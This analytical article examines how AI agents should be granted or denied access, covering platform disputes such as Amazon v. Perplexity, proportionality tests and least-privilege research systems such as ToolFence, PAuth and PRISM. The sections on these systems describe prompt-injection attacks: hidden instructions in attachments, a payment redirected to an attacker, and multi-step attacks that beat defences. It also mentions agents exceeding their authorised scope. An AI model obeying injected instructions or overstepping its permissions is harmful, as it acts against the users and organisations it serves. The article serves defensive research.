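The first principle, delegation, is that someone who may use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent, and a platform should need a strong reason to block that agent. The argument is that a delegate only uses a right the person already has. For example, when a patient cannot decide about treatment, a surrogate exercises the patient's authority, so blocking the surrogate blocks the patient. Pattison and colleagues also compare an agent to a web browser, arguing that a shop shouldn't refuse customers because of the browser they chose.

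An obvious reply is that platforms may already stop users from lending their accounts to other people. Pattison and colleagues answer that a friend who borrows an account gets something they would otherwise have to pay for, whereas a platform loses no customer when an agent uses the account. This answer works well for a film subscription, but it is less convincing where the agent's developer gains from the visit, for example by collecting data to train models. They treat that as a breach of the delegation, because the agent would be acting outside the scope its user set, but a platform may have no way to detect it.

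Under the second principle, transparency, platforms should disclose which agents they block and why, and agents should identify themselves and the people they act for. Without identification, a platform cannot tell a subscriber's agent from a malicious program using the subscriber's password. If the user could have visited anonymously, the agent would only have to show that somebody had authorised it. So the platform bears the burden of justification only towards agents that identify themselves.

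The third principle, proportional restriction, requires a platform's limit to pass the courts' suitability, necessity and balancing questions. The platform must also identify a concrete risk, supported by evidence about the kind of agent it wants to limit. Incidents, audits and observed misuse count as evidence. Safety tests that reveal a credible way for harm to occur also count, so a platform can act before any harm has happened.

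Pattison and colleagues accept several grounds for restriction:

- server load and infrastructure costs
- fraud and abuse
- safety, for instance where an agent could buy controlled substances
- the privacy of other people
- conduct that would be illegal if the user did it, provided the limit targets that conduct rather than all agents

In exceptional cases, they would also let a site keep agents out to preserve a space for humans, such as a support group. They reject limits meant to trap users' data, protect a platform's competitive position or prevent purely speculative harm. They are less certain about protecting advertising revenue, which they say "may also turn out" to be an illegitimate ground. They doubt that a platform can ban agents for failing to look at advertisements, since users may already block them.

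The most practical objection they face is cost. Platforms have told them that an agent answering one query can generate 20 times the traffic of a human user. They reply that most current load comes from programs collecting training data, which at one point in 2025 produced up to 32 times as much traffic as users' agents. Their principles would not protect those programs, and would still let a platform limit users' agents because of a demonstrated cost. The reply works as long as platforms can tell the two kinds of traffic apart, which depends on identification systems not yet in general use.

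Wikipedia's volunteers found an AI agent creating and editing articles in March 2026 and banned it. Pattison and colleagues consider the ban compatible with their principles because agents could quickly overwhelm the people who check edits. They answer critics who consider autonomous agents too dangerous by saying that they defend only agents that have authenticated credentials and stay within their users' instructions. They concede that people with better agents may take advantage of people with worse ones, and offer no easy solution.

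Among the accepted grounds, other people's privacy matters most for a permission review. Even a strong presumption in favour of the user gives way to the interests that data protection law protects. If the manager's agent would expose employees' messages, the security team has an accepted reason to limit it, but the team must still choose the mildest effective limit.

### Amazon v. Perplexity and the draft AI AGENT Act

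Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company, is a real dispute of this kind in the American courts. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and then sued. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that in the first ruling, on 9 March 2026, a district judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and barred its agents from Amazon's systems. The Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, suspended the order while it considered the case.

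On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

The court's view of the assistant resembles the browser comparison that Pattison and colleagues made a few weeks earlier. But the judges did not ask whether Amazon's ban was proportionate, and they said they were not creating a new legal regime for agents. They noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The judges thought Amazon unlikely to succeed under either the federal hacking law or its Californian counterpart, but no court has required Amazon to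 justify the ban to its customers.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest request on 10 September and left the August ruling in place. The case had meanwhile returned to the district court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law.

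That same weekend, Amazon began blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta. Its stated reasons show how a proportionality review might separate good grounds from bad ones. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself, which Pattison and colleagues would accept as a reason to refuse access. Amazon also says Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials, which Meta disputes. That would be a serious security ground if Amazon could support it with evidence, but a reviewer would then ask whether a limited login for agents would solve the problem without a ban.

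Amazon's complaint that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages is weaker. Customers may get less relevant suggestions, but they can judge that for themselves. The pages also serve Amazon's own interest in what people buy.

Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on McCarthy's post, sees no easy answer. If websites can enforce any contractual barrier, people may become liable because they didn't read the terms of every site they visit. But websites need some power to exclude hostile traffic, and he expects them to claim more power than they need.

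Legislation could place the burden on platforms more clearly. On 29 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, short for the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act. Pattison and colleagues describe their work as very close to it. The draft is meant to gather comments before a bill is introduced, so it binds nobody. Pattison and colleagues think the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency) could use existing law against a platform that promises full access while secretly blocking agents, but they doubt that it could create a general right of access.

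### Whether the agent's own interests count

A limit on an agent could in principle burden the agent as well as its user. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue that if some future AI systems qualified as persons, a court would look for the least restrictive way to prevent harm, and would usually prefer suspending a dangerous system, with its state preserved, to deleting it. They cite the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Eric Schwitzgebel among those who think sentience or consciousness might be enough for personhood. Others, including Yoshua Bengio and Mustafa Suleyman, oppose AI rights because they fear such rights would make dangerous systems harder to switch off. Alexander and Simon do not claim that any current system qualifies, and the ICO says that agents should not be considered legal entities, so a review of present-day permissions can leave out the agent's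 own interests.

### Whether the test works without public power

A critic could object that courts developed proportionality for cases where a state acts against people or companies that hold rights against it, as in *Oakes*, *Bank Mellat* and the SyRI case. A company that sets up an agent for its accounts department exercises no public power. Human rights law increasingly applies to relations between private parties, but Alexander and Simon note that this application is more controversial.

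The objection affects every stage of the test. A right entitles the affected person to a justification. If the suppliers and employees have no such entitlement, the company can treat their exposure as one drawback among others. The necessity question also constrains the company less, because a company that bears none of the harm has no reason to pay, say, an extra €50 a month for a less intrusive tool. The review would then become a cost-benefit calculation like the one in *Mathews*.

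Private disputes also tend to have rights on both sides, so it is less obvious who should have to justify what. Amazon owns its servers, but its customers have accounts that entitle them to shop there. The Canadian government, by contrast, had no rights of its own to weigh against David Oakes's.

The best reply to this objection is that data protection law already gives people rights against private organisations. The duties the AEPD describes apply to any controller, public or private, so the objection fails for personal data covered by EU or UK law. The employees whose data is in the shared inbox have a right, and the company must respect it and be able to show that it has. The process is still less strict than a court's, because the company makes the first assessment of its own case.

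The reply does not extend to platforms that limit users' agents. For these cases, Pattison and colleagues rely mainly on the moral principle that anyone with power over what other people may lawfully do should restrict them only when necessary, and as little as possible. They point out that the law has long protected screen readers and ad blockers, which also change how users receive a site's content. The principle is most persuasive when users have no alternative. A small bookshop that bans agents inconveniences its customers, who can buy the same book elsewhere, but a ban by a dominant marketplace can determine whether shopping agents are useful at all.

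Pattison and colleagues accept that current US law is largely against them, and they argue for changing it. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court affirmed that companies generally have no duty to help their competitors.

The objection succeeds for some permissions. If an agent edits a company's internal software and a mistake would harm only the company, nobody outside it is owed a justification. Least privilege and a sensible estimate of costs are enough, and a full proportionality review would add only paperwork. This changes if the software runs something other people depend on, such as payroll.

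An organisation can also adopt the burden of justification where no law imposes it. It could decide that outsiders' interests prevail unless the person requesting access shows good reason to override them. This would still differ from cost-benefit analysis, because missing evidence would count against access instead of being left out of the calculation. But those outsiders could not enforce the policy, and the organisation could abandon it when it became expensive.

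Who has to justify their position should therefore depend on whom the access affects. If an agent would reach other people's data or accounts, the person who wants the access should justify it, but if it would reach only what belongs to its user and affect nobody else, the person who wants to limit the access should justify the limit. Many requests involve both. The manager should have to justify letting the agent read employees' messages, and the security team should have to justify keeping the agent out of the manager's own task list.

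## Stating the purpose and checking that the access serves it

The person who has to justify a permission must first say what it is for. The wording matters because every later step of the test involves comparing the access with the stated purpose. If a manager wants an agent to "manage my email", then reading, sending and deleting messages all look necessary. If the manager only wants the date of Friday's meeting, a single calendar lookup may be enough, and the agent doesn't need permission to send or delete anything.

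A requester can get wide access by writing a wide aim. An aim can also justify too much access if it names the access instead of the result. "Search the whole inbox for invoices" makes access to the whole inbox necessary by definition, whereas "list the invoices we received this month" leaves open how the agent finds them.

### What the statement should contain

A usable statement says whose request it is, what result they want, who will receive it and when the work ends. For the shared inbox, it might look like this:

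| | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Whose request | The finance team | The accounts manager, who pays the suppliers |
| Result | Help with invoices | Supplier, amount and due date for each invoice received this month |
| For whom | Not stated | The manager only |
| By when | Ongoing | The last working day of the month |

The vague version could cover paying invoices, disputing them and writing to suppliers, none of which the usable version requires. The usable version also describes a result that somebody can check, which helps when the reviewer later asks whether the agent can do the job.

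Some security researchers propose a similar record for software to use. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) defines an "Intent Profile" with a purpose field for the agent's mission, expected outcomes and success criteria, and separate fields for its tasks, tools, data and prohibited behaviour. *AgentStripes* (2026), a checklist for judging how mature an agent is, checks whether a newcomer could tell from the documentation what the agent does, who it is for, and what it takes in and produces. Both describe an agent in general, but a permission review also needs a statement of purpose for the particular task, because the same agent may summarise invoices and later sort job applications.

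A request with several parts may need several statements of purpose. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to find duplicate records, show them, and delete the one the user approves. The paper's system writes a short-lived "intent certificate" that records what a request allows. It issues one certificate for finding and showing the records, and a second for deletion only after the user has picked a record.

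### Aims that cannot justify access

An unlawful aim cannot justify any access, however well the agent would achieve it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that developers build this limit into agents. An agent would serve its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) but refuse to take illegal actions. An "AI henchman", by contrast, would break the law whenever doing so served its principal. It might still obey many laws for the principal's benefit, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped.

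The proposal is limited to future agents that match human experts at any computer task, and O'Keefe and colleagues think the case is strongest where agents exercise government power. They give priority to central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law rather than demanding obedience to every law, and they would let an agent run some legal risk.

A reviewer can likewise refuse plainly criminal aims at once and send doubtful ones to a lawyer. The reviewer, however, sees only the stated aim. Collecting competitors' prices is usually lawful, but an agent given that task might break into a website to get them. A law-following agent would guard against unlawful methods the request doesn't mention.

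A user's aim can be lawful but outside that user's authority. A manager who is not allowed to see colleagues' salaries does not gain that right by asking an agent that can open the payroll database. Surapani and colleagues connect this to the "confused deputy" problem, in which an intermediary uses authority that the person making the request may lack. Under Zhu and Wang's rule, a request can narrow an application's existing permissions but never widen them. This does not fully solve the payroll problem, because the application may have more authority than its user, so the reviewer has to check the user's authority too.

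The aim must also come from the principal, not from something the agent read. Zhu and Wang derive authority only from the user's authenticated message. Attachments, web pages, tool results and the agent's memory can inform its work but cannot add to its authority. If a user asks for a summary of an attachment and the attachment tells the agent to export all records, the export has no legitimate aim, even if the user could have requested it.

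Some instructions in outside content serve the user's aim, so a rule that the agent ignore them all would be too strict. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to log in to a website. The site emails a one-time code and tells the agent to enter it on a confirmation page, and following that instruction serves the user's aim. Outside content can supply facts and steps for an aim the user already has, but it should not give the agent a new aim.

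### How ToolFence turns a request into a limit

Reviewing each aim by hand would be slow in an office that gives agents hundreds of tasks a day. Some research systems derive the limit from the request automatically. Michael and Roesner's *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 systems that let permissions vary between users and found five that predict the policy from context, such as the user's query, without asking the user to write one.

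ToolFence sets its initial limit before the agent reads any untrusted content:

1. A language model classifies the available tools by effect, such as reading, communicating or moving money. It also marks sensitive inputs, such as the recipient of a payment. It works from tool descriptions that the operator of the system controls.
2. A language model receives the user's request and the tool information, but no emails, web pages or other outside content. It writes the smallest set of permissions that it judges the request to need. Its instructions warn that "mentioning a hotel does not authorize a reservation". It must also support each permission to change something with evidence from the request.
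3. Ordinary software checks that evidence against the request. It takes the effect labels from the operator's list, so the model cannot present a payment as a harmless read.
4. Each permission specifies a tool, where its sensitive inputs must come from and, for actions that change something, how many times the agent may use it. A sensitive value must appear in the request or a trusted record, or come from a source that the permission names.

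If the user asks the agent to pay $100 to BillPay, the permission covers one payment of that amount to that recipient. If a malicious message then leads the agent to try to pay $100 to Mallory instead, the software blocks the payment, even though the tool and the amount are correct. It also blocks a second payment to BillPay. If the task turns out to need a step the original permissions didn't cover, a separate model can review it and approve a new permission.

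Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with four language models on four sets of simulated attacks. One of the 16 combinations could not finish because the material was too long for the model. In the other 15, ToolFence had the lowest attack success rate of the defences tested, or tied for it. With the model Qwen3-max, the results were:

| Test | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ToolFence | Tasks completed without attacks, no defence | Tasks completed without attacks, ToolFence |
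|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: instructions hidden in content | 21.2% | 0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| MCPTox: malicious tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| ASB: hidden instructions and planted memories | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| AgentLAB: attacks spread over many steps | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

The AgentLAB attacks succeeded most often because they spread instructions across several records, which made a harmful action look like a necessary part of the task. The model reviewing new permissions could then approve it. A limit derived from the purpose protects less when an attacker can make the harmful step appear to serve that purpose.

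In a separate experiment, ToolFence's full set of checks let through five of 285 unauthorised actions, all from one banking task. In that task, the user's own request contained the attacker's account number, described as their new landlord's, so the software could not tell that the user had named the wrong person.

### PAuth and the exact call a task implies

ToolFence checks calls on the agent's side. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, which puts the check at the services holding the data or money. The user signs the text of the task, and every service involved receives a copy. Each service uses its own language model to translate the text into a short program. Ordinary software then works out from the program which calls that service should expect.

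In one example, the user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. Chase works out that the transfer to Citi should be the balance divided by four. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 and signs the figure so that the agent cannot change it. Chase then accepts a transfer of $300. If the agent requests $301 or names a different recipient, Chase asks the user whether to allow it.

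Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, 95 adapted from AgentDojo and five they wrote about shopping. They also made 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 and referred them to the user. All 100 tasks ran without extra approval when the wording specified every detail, but only 71 did with the original wording.

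The other 29 tasks left something for the agent to look up or guess. In one, the agent had to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to the "necessary channels". The revised version gave her name and email address and listed the channels "general" and "random". The perfect score therefore depends on someone supplying such details first. PAuth also assumes the user reviews each task carefully before submitting it.

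This design gains precision but reduces the user's privacy, because every service receives the full text of the task. A bank that needs to check one payment may also learn why the user is making it and what else the user has asked the agent to do.

### How ambiguous requests produce the wrong limit

*ceLLMate* (2025) presents a system for agents that use a web browser. A language model reads only the user's request and a list of ready-made permissions, then chooses the smallest set that would complete the task. In a test with 209 shopping, travel and software tasks, each of three models chose exactly the right set at least 94% of the time in every category.

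The models made different kinds of mistakes. When a user wanted to create a wishlist and add a sofa costing less than $300, a model instead allowed the agent to add items to the shopping cart. When a user wanted to create a board and rename it, a model set the limit too narrowly and allowed only the creation. Models also sometimes set limits too wide, for example by adding permissions for optional extras when the user wanted only to create a GitHub repository.

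Those tasks were clearer than many real requests because the researchers had rewritten them to include details such as price limits. ceLLMate refuses all access when a request does not name a website, as in "purchase a coffee maker". This is safe, but the user then has to rewrite the request. Even a permission with a clear limit may also need a cap on how many times it can be used. Permission to check out a cart worth less than $50 would let an agent buy two carts worth $49 each, unless the permission is limited to one purchase.

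Zhu and Wang found that writing an accurate limit was harder than enforcing one. In their tests with real models, no unsafe action ran to completion, but the system still accepted unsafe authority at rates of 9% to 27%, always as drafts that it did not carry out. They identify the precision of the certificates as the main remaining problem.

A limit that is too narrow can leave the user worse off than having no defence. Li and colleagues tested a version of ToolFence that could not add permissions during a task. With Llama 3.3 70B under attack, this version completed 35.8% of tasks, compared with 44.3% for the full version and 40.1% for the agent with no defence.

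*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark in which leading models withheld access that tasks needed and also granted access that the tasks did not need. Making a model more cautious would not fix both mistakes. When a request is ambiguous, the agent would do better to ask a question. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent restate its understanding of the task for the user to confirm.

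### Evidence that the agent can do the task

Access serves a purpose only if the agent can use it to achieve that purpose. The four models in Li and colleagues' study completed between 52% and 75% of the AgentDojo tasks with no attack or defence in place. None of them is among the strongest models now available, so these figures are a poor guide to what a current agent can do. But they show why a reviewer should ask for a success rate instead of assuming that the agent will succeed.

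An agent that often fails may still pass a lenient suitability test because it sometimes advances the aim, but its failures weaken the case for access. If only half its attempts produce a usable invoice summary, it goes through the employees' messages twice, on average, for each usable summary. A failed attempt intrudes on their privacy as much as a successful one but gives the manager nothing, so the reviewer should also consider the success rate at the balancing stage. An agent that almost never succeeds should fail the suitability test, because nobody can reasonably expect the access to help.

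The best evidence is a trial of the same model with the same tools on similar tasks. The trial can use invented messages and test accounts, as AgentDojo does, to show whether the agent can use such data well without giving it access to real people's data. The Dutch court in the SyRI case did not require the state to prove in advance that its system worked, but a company that can run a trial cheaply has less excuse for having no evidence.

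The trial should also apply the limits that the agent will have in practice, because a good result with unrestricted access would be weak evidence of how well the agent works under those limits. In Li and colleagues' tests without attacks, a stricter defence called CaMeL reduced the share of tasks that Qwen3-max completed from 66.3% to 43.1%.

Each permission needs its own evidence, because the agent's success at the whole task does not show that every permission helped. If an agent meant to summarise invoices does so equally well without permission to send email, that permission does not serve the aim.

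### Broad purposes and access kept for later

The ICO explains that under data protection law's purpose limitation principle, organisations must be clear about why they collect personal information and use it in ways people would reasonably expect. The ICO warns that organisations could define an agent's purposes too broadly to cover everything it might do. A purpose such as "supporting staff productivity" would be too broad, because it could justify reading almost any document in the company. The ICO recommends setting a specific purpose for each stage of processing, so that the organisation can work out what type of information it needs and how much.

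*Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that a system's purpose cannot be too wide apart from how the system is programmed. On this view, if an agent accesses too much data, the developer is at fault for not restricting its tools. The objection is right that a written purpose has no effect unless software enforces it. But the ICO is warning about purposes that organisations choose, and a developer cannot set sensible restrictions without knowing what the access is for.

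The ICO's advice against granting access for possible later use can be inconvenient to follow. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives the example of an agent that summarises the open issues in one GitHub repository. The agent needs two read-only tools, but a common type of access token gives it about 40, 16 of which can make changes, and covers every repository the user can access. The broad token would save a second request if the user next asked the agent to fix some code, but under purpose limitation that task needs its own justification.

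Access can also outlast its purpose within a single task. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that needs a particular file for one step and keeps access to it afterwards. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) treats scheduling follow-ups to a one-off task and using a tool beyond the authorised purpose as separate breaches. An end date in the statement of purpose deals with the first breach, but an agent can commit the second while its access is still valid. If the company later wants to use the same inbox to find out which employees are slow to answer suppliers, it needs a new statement and a new review, even if the agent's access has not expired.

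## Finding the least intrusive permission that still does the task

After accepting the purpose and seeing evidence that the agent can achieve it, a reviewer asks whether the agent could do so with less access. Security engineers have asked much the same question for half a century. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out least privilege as a design principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975).

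### Why organisations settled for job roles

Taken literally, the principle calls for a new set of permissions for every task. An accounts clerk would gain access to one supplier's file to check an invoice and lose it ten minutes later. Noyan (2026) explains in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that companies attach permissions to job roles instead, because changing a person's permissions for each task takes up other people's time. The clerk therefore has year-round access to everything an accounts clerk might need.

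Much of this standing access goes unused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a 2023 Microsoft report that found accounts and programs across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a 2022 study by Koishybayev and colleagues that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 serverless applications, which are programs that a cloud provider runs only when called. It found that 47.7% had more permissions than they needed, and 18.8% had an unnecessary ability to gain further privileges.

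These percentages measure different things. Microsoft's figure is the share of permissions in use. The other studies counted programs with any excess permissions, so a program with one counts the same as a program with fifty. None of the figures is specific to AI agents.

Usage is also an imperfect guide to necessity. A company may use its permission to restore a backup only once in five years but badly need it then, while an agent may regularly use a tool it could do without. To find out whether access is necessary, someone has to compare how the task goes with and without it.

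### The necessity test as a comparison

Let p(g) be the chance that the agent completes the task under permission g, and let h(g) be the expected harm to other people. To calculate the expected harm, the reviewer multiplies each possible harm by its probability and adds the results. A certain effect, such as the agent reading an employee's message about sick leave, counts in full. A requested permission r fails the necessity test if there is an available alternative g for which:

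p(g) ≥ p(r) and h(g) < h(r)

The alternative has to work at least as well and do less harm.

Suppose the manager asks for an agent that can read the whole shared inbox and send email from it. The reviewer scores each harm in points. The agent is certain to read the employees' messages, which scores 4 points. There is also a 2% chance that hidden instructions make the agent email personnel details to a stranger. That harm scores 300 points, so a 2% chance of it adds 6, for a total of 10. The table compares this request with three alternatives, using invented figures.

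| Permission | Chance of a usable summary | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Read and send, whole inbox | 92% | 10 |
| Read only, whole inbox | 92% | 4 |
| Read only, personnel messages in a closed folder | 92% | 1 |
| Read only, listed suppliers | 90% | 0.5 |

The request fails because the agent does just as well without permission to send. Read-only access to the whole inbox also fails, because closing off the personnel folder gives the same success rate with less harm. Read-only access with that folder closed passes, because no other option in the table works as well and does less harm.

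The reviewer reached this result without having to decide how many points of harm a usable summary is worth. An option that succeeds as often and harms people less is better however one weighs benefit against harm.

Reviewers can make many comparisons without harm scores. If one permission allows everything another does and more, the narrower one will rarely do more harm, so the reviewer only has to check that the agent can still do the task with it. Scores become important when the options cause different kinds of harm. If one permission exposed employees' health details and another put suppliers' payments at risk, the reviewer would have to compare a loss of privacy with a loss of money.

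Small trials cannot reliably show which of two permissions works better when their success rates are close. If an agent produces a usable summary in 46 of 50 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. A reviewer who sees 46 successes with wide access and 45 with narrow access therefore has almost no evidence of which works better. The manager has to justify exposing other people's messages, and so would have to run more trials or accept the narrow permission.

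### When the safer option works slightly less well

The supplier list does half as much harm as the closed folder but produces two fewer usable summaries per hundred attempts. Both pass the strict test, so the reviewer has to choose between them at the balancing stage.

This strictness can let a harmful permission pass. If the closed folder had succeeded 91.9% of the time instead of 92%, read-only access to the whole inbox would have passed too, despite doing four times as much harm. A reviewer can follow the more flexible Canadian approach by accepting a small loss of success, d, so that r fails if p(g) ≥ p(r) − d and h(g) < h(r). If d is two percentage points, the closed folder fails because the supplier list does less harm and its success rate is within the allowed loss.

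The allowance brings back part of the trade-off between success and harm that the strict test avoids. It lets the reviewer give up two percentage points of success for any reduction in harm, even a trivial one, so the reviewer should also require the harm to fall by a meaningful amount. If the allowance is used repeatedly, an option that succeeds 92% of the time could be replaced by one at 90%, then one at 88%, until the agent barely works. The reviewer can prevent this by always measuring the loss from the original request, which here sets a floor of 90%.

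### How to generate alternatives

The test compares only the options on the list. If the manager lists the whole inbox and nothing else, the whole inbox passes, however much harm it does. A short list can make almost any permission look necessary, so the reviewer needs a routine for making it longer. One approach is to reduce the requested permission along one dimension at a time:

1. Remove each tool in turn and repeat the trial.
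2. Replace permission to change things with read-only access.
3. Limit the folders, recipients or amounts that the agent can specify.
4. Return only the sender, amount and due date instead of the full message.
5. Shorten the access, or grant the riskiest part only when the agent reaches the step that needs it.
6. Stop the agent from passing its access to other agents.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives an example of granting access in stages. An agent fixing a failing software build reads the code to diagnose the fault, then obtains write permission, and gives it up after submitting the fix. In an illustrative simulation, the agent holds write access for six minutes instead of 20.

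The agent could also work on a copy of the data. With an export of this month's supplier messages, it could find the invoices but couldn't delete the originals or see new mail. But the data could also leak from the copy, and somebody has to remember to delete it. If a task ends in an email or a payment, the agent could draft it for a person to send. The agent then doesn't need permission to send anything, though the person has to spend time checking the draft.

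A service's own permissions may be too coarse to set the limit the reviewer wants. Sharma and colleagues argue that dividing OAuth scopes more finely would not solve this, so the company would also need to check the details of each call.

After trying the reductions separately, the reviewer has to test them together. For example, if an agent can find the amount due in either the message or its attachment, it can lose access to one of them and still do the task, but it will fail if it loses access to both.

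The best alternative may be a different way of doing the task rather than a reduced version of the request. In the AEPD's guest-list example, the organisation asks the organiser about one employee, so it doesn't need the list. A requester with a tool in mind may not think of such alternatives, so somebody else who knows the work should also suggest options. The reviewer should record why each rejected option was inadequate.

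### Why there can be several minimal permissions

Even a long list of options may not include a single smallest permission for a task. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, studied Microsoft's and Google's published tables of the permissions that allow each operation on their services. Xu calls a set of permissions minimal for a task if no other set that is enough for the task allows only part of what the first set allows.

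On Microsoft Graph, the interface to many of Microsoft's business services, 30% to 33% of tasks had at least two minimal sets of permissions that allowed different things. On Google's services, 3.2% did. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so these figures don't measure how often working agents run into the problem.

One of Xu's examples is reading the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. One permission that allows this covers 286 operations in 10 services, and 144 of those operations can change something. Another covers 565 operations in 27 services, but only 61 of the operations can change anything. A company worried about damage to its data would prefer the wider permission, while one worried about exposure would prefer the narrower one.

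Minimal permissions for the same task can differ much more. For managing projects in Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, one minimal permission covers 248 operations and another 12,247. Ratings don't always reflect these differences. Microsoft's four-level scale gives the same rating to two minimal permissions for one task, although one reaches 355 endpoints (the addresses where programs request operations) and the other 11.

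Xu also gave six leading models lists of sufficient permissions and told them to pick the one that granted the least additional authority. They chose a minimal permission 99% of the time. Xu also compared the options by the number of operations, changes and services they allowed and by whether they gave administrative control. But in 22% of the choices, another listed option was at least as restrictive on all four measures and more restrictive on at least one.

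A permission can satisfy least privilege because the provider offers no narrower version of it, yet fail the necessity test because a different permission would do the same task with less harm. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permission.

### Removing tools to see what the task needs

Xu cites an argument from 2003 that no general method can compute the least privilege for every program, so practical systems have to estimate it. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, do this by experiment. They define a tool's necessity as the fall in the success rate when the agent loses that tool. Their system needs a set of tasks, the available tools and a sandbox, which is a simulated environment that resets after each run. It then works in four steps:

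1. It runs the tasks with every tool available, then with different tools missing.
2. It trains a model on the results to predict the success rate for combinations it has not tried. Trying them all is impractical, since even 20 tools allow more than a million combinations.
3. It groups tasks with similar needs, so that a company can review a few sets of permissions instead of one for each task.
4. For each group, it looks for a set of tools that keeps the predicted success rate above a floor and leaves an attacker as little as possible to reach. It produces several candidates for an administrator to choose from.

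One of the agents had 47 tools and had to find out from the logs why a software release had failed, then file a bug report. With all 47 tools, it succeeded 93% of the time. Its success rate fell to 5% without the tool for reading cloud files and to 8% without the tool for creating reports. Removing the command line made no measurable difference, although the agent had used it to search the logs in 31% of runs. Without it, the agent read copies of the logs in cloud storage. A company that judged necessity by usage would have kept the command line, which can run almost anything.

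Luo and colleagues tested PRISM on 325 tasks from three public test sets. PRISM cut the average number of tools from about 46 to 10, and agents completed 78.2% of tasks, compared with 79.4% when they had every tool. An attacker who took control through the most useful tool could reach 15.9% of the high-risk tools. Agents carried out at least one high-risk action in 6.1% of 486 simulated injection attacks, down from 58.2%.

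The 1.2-point gap in task success is not statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the two rates are equal. A reviewer following the Canadian approach would probably accept such a small loss anyway. When Luo and colleagues varied PRISM's own allowance for lost performance, task success ranged from 76.4% to 79.1% and the attacker's reach from 14.2% to 21.8%. Someone still has to decide which combination is acceptable.

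In 6.8% of sessions, PRISM could not confidently match the task to a group. It then granted only the tools that the two most likely groups shared and asked the user to approve the rest. Luo and colleagues do not separately count the tasks that failed because PRISM withheld a needed tool. They warn that real services return more varied results than simulated ones, so tools that were enough in the sandbox may not be enough in practice. The tests used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a newer model may need different tools.

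### Predicting permissions from the task

PRISM has to run many trials before it can set permissions. Noyan's system sets them when a task arrives, using the text of the request, the department it comes from and the company's policy. It grants a permission only if the department's role allows it, a small language model predicts that the task needs it, and no company rule forbids combining it with another permission.

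Noyan tested the system on invented office tasks from six departments, with each task labelled with the permissions it needed from a list of 15. The model was trained on 500 tasks and tested on another 100. Noyan weighted each permission from one to three by how dangerous it was, and compared the results with an agent that always had all 15. Restricting permissions by department role alone cut the weighted exposure by 27.9%, while the full system cut it by 84.4%. The difference roughly indicates how much protection companies lose when they grant access by role instead of by task.

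The full system also withheld at least one needed permission in 23% of tasks. The 84.4% includes those refusals because the measure counts every permission removed, needed or not, so a system that refused everything would score 100%.

Before the experiments, Noyan decided that a usable system should withhold needed access in fewer than 10% of tasks, and that on average at least 90% of its grants of each permission should be correct. No version met both conditions. At one common setting, Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, withheld needed access in 11% of tasks and granted excess access in 42%. The figures for Noyan's smaller model were 21% and 23%.

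Noyan attributes much of the remaining error to permissions that are too coarse. Permission to read a database covers both harmless and sensitive records, so even a perfect prediction would sometimes grant too much. The test tasks contained no attacks, and Noyan expects the model to grant too much if an attacker can alter the task description.

### Hiding risky tools until the agent needs them

An agent's needs change during a task. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes risk-aware causal gating, which chooses the agent's tools again at every step. Someone first has to describe what each tool requires and produces, how risky it is, and which facts must be true before the agent may use it.

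The software then searches for a short chain of tools that leads to the goal and shows the agent only the tools for the next step. It hides a risky tool until a trusted source has confirmed the required facts. For example, an agent replying to an email can search, read and draft, but it cannot see the sending tool until a trusted source has confirmed the recipient.

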